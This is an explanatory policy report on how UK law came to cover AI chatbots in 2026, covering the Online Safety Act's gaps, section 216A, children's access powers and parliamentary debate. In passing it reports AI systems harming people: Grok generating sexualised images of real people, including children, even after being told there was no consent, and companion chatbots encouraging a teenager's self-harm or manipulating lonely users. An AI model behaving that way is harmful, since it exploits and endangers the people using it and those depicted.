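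Julia Lopez, the Conservative spokesperson, had "some sympathy" with the petitioners, although her party had passed the Act. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), she said the Act was large and complex and had caught some sites that posed little or no risk. Murray replied that Ofcom had to take a service's size and risk into account. He would not exempt all small services, because some of the most dangerous forums, including ones that encourage suicide, are small. The same reasoning applies to companion chatbots, whose makers may be much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

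On 4 November, Baroness Deech had come closer to opposing new rules specifically for chatbots. She told the Lords that she had asked ChatGPT how it treated people who wrote to it about suicide, and it had said it responded with compassion and directed them to human help. She thought it might do unhappy people some good and did not want further limits on free speech. A chatbot's description of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how it behaves, especially compared with the test another peer had described minutes earlier. Her wider point that chatbots might help unhappy people was sounder, and Samaritans later made a similar point about the comfort some users find. The health minister accepted that AI could help people but said it must not replace trained professionals.

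In the repeal debate, Jim McMahon, a Labour MP who supported protecting children online, said the United States regarded further regulation of social media platforms as an infringement of trade and free speech. He asked what the UK would do when it had to choose. The question also applied to Kendall's promise, because most of the leading chatbot companies are American. Murray answered that the Act guaranteed freedom of expression and that adults could still see legal content, but he did not say what the government would do if the US government objected.

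## How the promise became law in 2026, and what remained to be done

In January 2026, a scandal over sexualised images pushed ministers to act on chatbots. People were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social media platform X, to make pictures that showed real people, including children, undressed. By the end of April, Parliament had given ministers a power to bring chatbots of every kind under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. As of early December, ministers do not appear to have used it to bring any new rule into force.

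### Grok and the February announcement

Ofcom opened an investigation into X that month, citing "deeply concerning reports" about the images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X publicly held users responsible in its response, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

Ofcom could investigate because X is a user-to-user service and people were sharing the pictures there. If people had made the pictures with a standalone image generator and kept them to themselves, Ofcom could have required at most age checks from the generator's maker.

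Ofcom had clear authority over X but still moved slowly. On 14 October, nine months after opening the case, it said it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and complaint handling. The article also cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when told they had not consented.

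The criminal law changed faster. Creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking for one, has been an offence since 6 February, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The offence applies to the person who types the request, but it does not cover what the company behind the chatbot must do to prevent such images.

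Kendall told MPs in December that she would legislate if that was needed to cover the missing chatbots. Prime Minister Keir Starmer addressed the companies on 16 February, and the UK government's press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, dropped her condition. It said the government would "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the Act's illegal content duties. The notes at the end described a weaker measure, an amendment "to allow the government to require" this of chatbots outside the Act. The notes more accurately described what Parliament later passed.

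### The amendment of 2 March and Kidron's alternative

The government tabled its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill on 2 March. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told peers that work with Ofcom had found an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI, with standalone services left unregulated. In November 2025, Hanson had been unable to tell the Lords whether the Act covered Replika, a companion chatbot that creates a character for one user. He and Levitt now wrote that it did not, based on the description peers had heard.

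Baroness Kidron wanted Parliament to impose duties directly. One version of her amendment on child sexual abuse images, number 209 in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, required the same kind of risk assessment as the text peers had debated in November. It gave providers regulated by the Online Safety Act two working days to tell Ofcom about any risk they found. The government's amendment covered many more crimes than Kidron's but required nothing of companies until a minister used the power.

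Kidron had more success in getting evidence held by chatbots and other services preserved after a child dies. Hanson and Levitt credited her amendments with prompting a new requirement that coroners in England and Wales notify Ofcom within five working days of most deaths of children aged five or over. Ofcom can then order companies to preserve the child's data. In chatbot cases, the messages may be the main evidence of what happened, as they were for Megan Garcia.

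But the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explains the amendments to peers, says ministers can apply the automatic orders only to kinds of service the Online Safety Act already regulates. The orders would therefore not cover a standalone companion chatbot until ministers brought it under the Act. The coroners' duty was also not in force when the bill became law.

### What the new power allows

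The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act, and that section took effect the same day. It lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulations, for two purposes:

- to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content; and
- to reduce the risk of harm from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

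An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, however little of its content is AI-generated. This definition removes the distinctions that decided coverage in 2025. A companion chatbot with no character library and ChatGPT answering without searching both qualify. A photo-editing site with one AI feature would also appear to qualify. Ministers can therefore exempt some kinds of service, or set thresholds that a service must meet before the duties apply.

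Regulations can give AI companies the same illegal content duties as social media platforms and search engines, or similar ones written for chatbots. They can also extend Ofcom's powers to AI services, including those to demand information and impose fines. They can require the companies to pay fees to Ofcom, and can apply to companies based abroad as well as in the UK.

Ministers can also amend the parts of the Online Safety Act that mention automated tools or bots. This may matter for the priority offence of *intentionally* encouraging or assisting suicide, because it is not obvious whose intention counts when a model has written the words. Regulations could settle this, but section 216A itself does not.

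Both Houses must debate and approve a draft before any regulations take effect.

### Whether protection was already "a requirement in law"

In May 2026, Kendall said that protection from illegal content was already "a requirement in law" for chatbots. This was broadly true of Character.AI and of chatbots that search the live web, but not because of the new Act. The illegal content duties had applied to user-to-user and search services since March 2025. Kendall's statement was untrue of standalone chatbots, which she had promised to cover. Section 216A allows but does not require the Secretary of State to make regulations, and until one does, the illegal content duties do not apply to makers of standalone chatbots.

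Like Kendall, UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) treated the power to make a rule as the rule itself. It reported the day after Royal Assent that the Act meant chatbots "are required to protect users from illegal content". MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said more carefully that chatbots "are set to be brought into scope".

The Crime and Policing Act created some offences that apply directly to AI companies. Wiggin describes one as making or supplying a chatbot that produces particular prohibited content. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the new offences target generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material, and apply to companies as well as individuals. On that description, they would not cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself.

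### Legal content that harms children

Section 216A does not cover material that is legal but harmful to under-18s, although the children's safety duties do on social media. Ministers could use it against a chatbot that helped someone groom a child, but not to stop a companion chatbot from giving a 14-year-old extreme dieting tips or telling a lonely boy that his parents did not understand him, unless the conversation also involved a crime.

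A second Act passed that April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, partly fills this gap. Its *Part 3 Online safety etc* inserts section 214A into the Online Safety Act. Ministers can use this section to make companies keep children below a chosen age off particular internet services, or away from particular features, to protect them from harm, including harm from content. The section's examples concern time limits and contact with strangers, and none mentions AI. But "internet services" is broad enough to include chatbots, so ministers could bar under-16s from companion apps, or make companies turn off role-play for them in general assistants.

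This power lets ministers restrict children's access to a service, whereas the children's safety duties require a company to make its service safer for the children who use it. If ministers set the age limit at 16, a ban would not protect 17-year-olds. It would also work only if teenagers could not easily get round the age checks, and the British boy who used Character.AI at 13 had installed a VPN to reach it.

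Ministers have less freedom to leave section 214A unused. Under the Act, the Secretary of State "must" use it to make whatever provision they consider appropriate after a national consultation, *Growing up in the online world*. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, the first regulations are due within 12 months of a progress statement. If ministers miss that date, they must explain why and lay the regulations six months later.

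In June 2026, the government announced a ban on sexualised chatbots for under-18s. The ban would cover some of the worst messages in the cases that had prompted the debate, since both Sewell Setzer's mother and the British family described sexually explicit conversations. It would not cover a chatbot that was affectionate and manipulative but never sexual. Ministers would also still have to turn the announcement into law.

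The consultation ran from March to May and drew more than 116,000 responses, 14,000 of them from children and young people, according to Illingworth's *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (2026). The government published its response on 7 August. Its main measure was a ban on social media for under-16s, due to take effect in spring 2027.

Illingworth complains that young people's most frequent request, for companies to label AI-generated content, does not appear in the response. The title slightly overstates the evidence, because the request came from seven events the government held, not from all 14,000 young respondents. Still, the consultation had set out to hear from children, and the response gave them no reason for refusing their most common request.

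### Too much power, or too little action

Critics faulted the legislation for opposite reasons. One, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers. Lawyers call a provision like section 216A a Henry VIII power because it lets a minister change an Act of Parliament without a new Act.

The government replied in its memorandum that chatbots change quickly and that ministers should not have to wait for another suitable bill. It said it could not yet write detailed duties because it still had to consult and gather evidence. It also called the power "constrained and predictable", since ministers could use it only for the two stated purposes and would mostly copy existing duties.

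Section 216A does limit ministers. They cannot use it to regulate political opinions that are lawful to express, for example, or to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm. The argument about evidence is weaker, because the same memorandum took a different approach to a planned register of people convicted of child cruelty. For the register, the government said the bill would settle who was covered and what the regime was, leaving technical detail to regulations. For chatbots, it left all of this to regulations. By then it knew which chatbots the Online Safety Act did not cover, and it had already announced that all of them would have illegal content duties. Parliament could have written those duties into the bill and left the details until later.

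Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation thought the government was doing too little. He called Starmer's February announcement a "welcome downpayment" and asked for a new Online Safety Act that treated product safety as a cost of doing business in the UK. He was speaking before the government tabled its amendment, but "downpayment" also describes section 216A well, because the government had gained the power to act but put off deciding what to require. The NSPCC's chief executive, Chris Sherwood, also welcomed the February plans and said that if ministers delivered them quickly, they would protect children far better than a blanket social media ban.

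Ministers never fully answered Burrows. In the memorandum, they said they would make regulations after consulting, "if the evidence supports this course of action". This was close to their wording before Christmas and much weaker than Starmer's promise to force every provider to comply.

### The position in December 2026

By 8 September, Kendall's department no longer led on the subject. Lisa Nandy, Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, made the government's next major statement on protecting children online that day, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Ian Murray, who had told MPs in December 2025 that the government would act on chatbots if the evidence required it, was now the minister for online safety.

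Official descriptions of the Online Safety Act had not changed. In an October overview for the House of Commons Library, Woodhouse described it as applying to user-to-user and search services. Murray (2026) described its duties the same way on 16 November in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. He was laying before Parliament a new code and changes to four others. Among other things, these recommend that services ban users who generate child sexual abuse content. None of this would bind a standalone chatbot. If regulations under section 216A had been in force, both descriptions would have been out of date.

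It is less clear how far ministers had got in preparing regulations. The spring consultation asked about restricting children's use of chatbots, which section 214A covers. The government had also promised to consult before using section 216A, and may or may not have counted the spring consultation towards that. The Crime and Policing Act should settle the matter, because by 31 December 2026 the Secretary of State must either have laid draft regulations before Parliament or report on progress towards making them. Ministers could meet the deadline with a report alone, without proposing any duties. Even a draft laid in December would probably not take effect until 2027, because both Houses would have to approve it.

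In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that Ofcom had added 450 staff for online safety and would need more resources for the social media ban. He said that when Ofcom reached the limits of the Act, it would consider what else it could do, which might include seeking new powers. His example was a suicide forum, but the same applied to chatbots. A month later, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions that imposed no obligations on their makers.

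Some parliamentarians doubted that extending the existing rules would be enough. On 3 November, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from Kidron, Lorna Woods and two former ministers who had helped shape the Act (*The Online Safety Act: implementation and impact*, 2026). The chair, Baroness Keeley, began by citing an Ofcom report that children were coming across harmful material about as often as before, although the children's safety duties had been in force for nine months. She asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims. Nine months is a short time to judge the Act, but the finding weakens the assumption that chatbots would become safe for children once the same duties applied to them.

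The call that month for safety tests before release came from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. The committee of MPs, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, identified ten things missing from the UK's approach to AI, including evidence of safety before a product's release, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop dangerous systems. The MPs were concerned mainly with the most capable models, so their proposals might not apply to a small companion app.

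Such tests would treat a chatbot more like a toy or a medicine, whose maker has to show that it is safe before selling it. Ministers could probably use section 216A to demand part of this, because the illegal content duties begin with a risk assessment. But that assessment would cover only crime, so a companion chatbot could pass it and still leave a teenager dependent on it, which was among the harms MPs had raised with Murray a year earlier.

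The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a related conclusion on 14 September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and said large developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their models. Many companion apps could raise that problem, because a small company can build one on a model that a much larger company trained. Section 216A allows ministers to put duties on the provider of the service. If they go no further, the small company would answer to Ofcom for what the larger company's model wrote.
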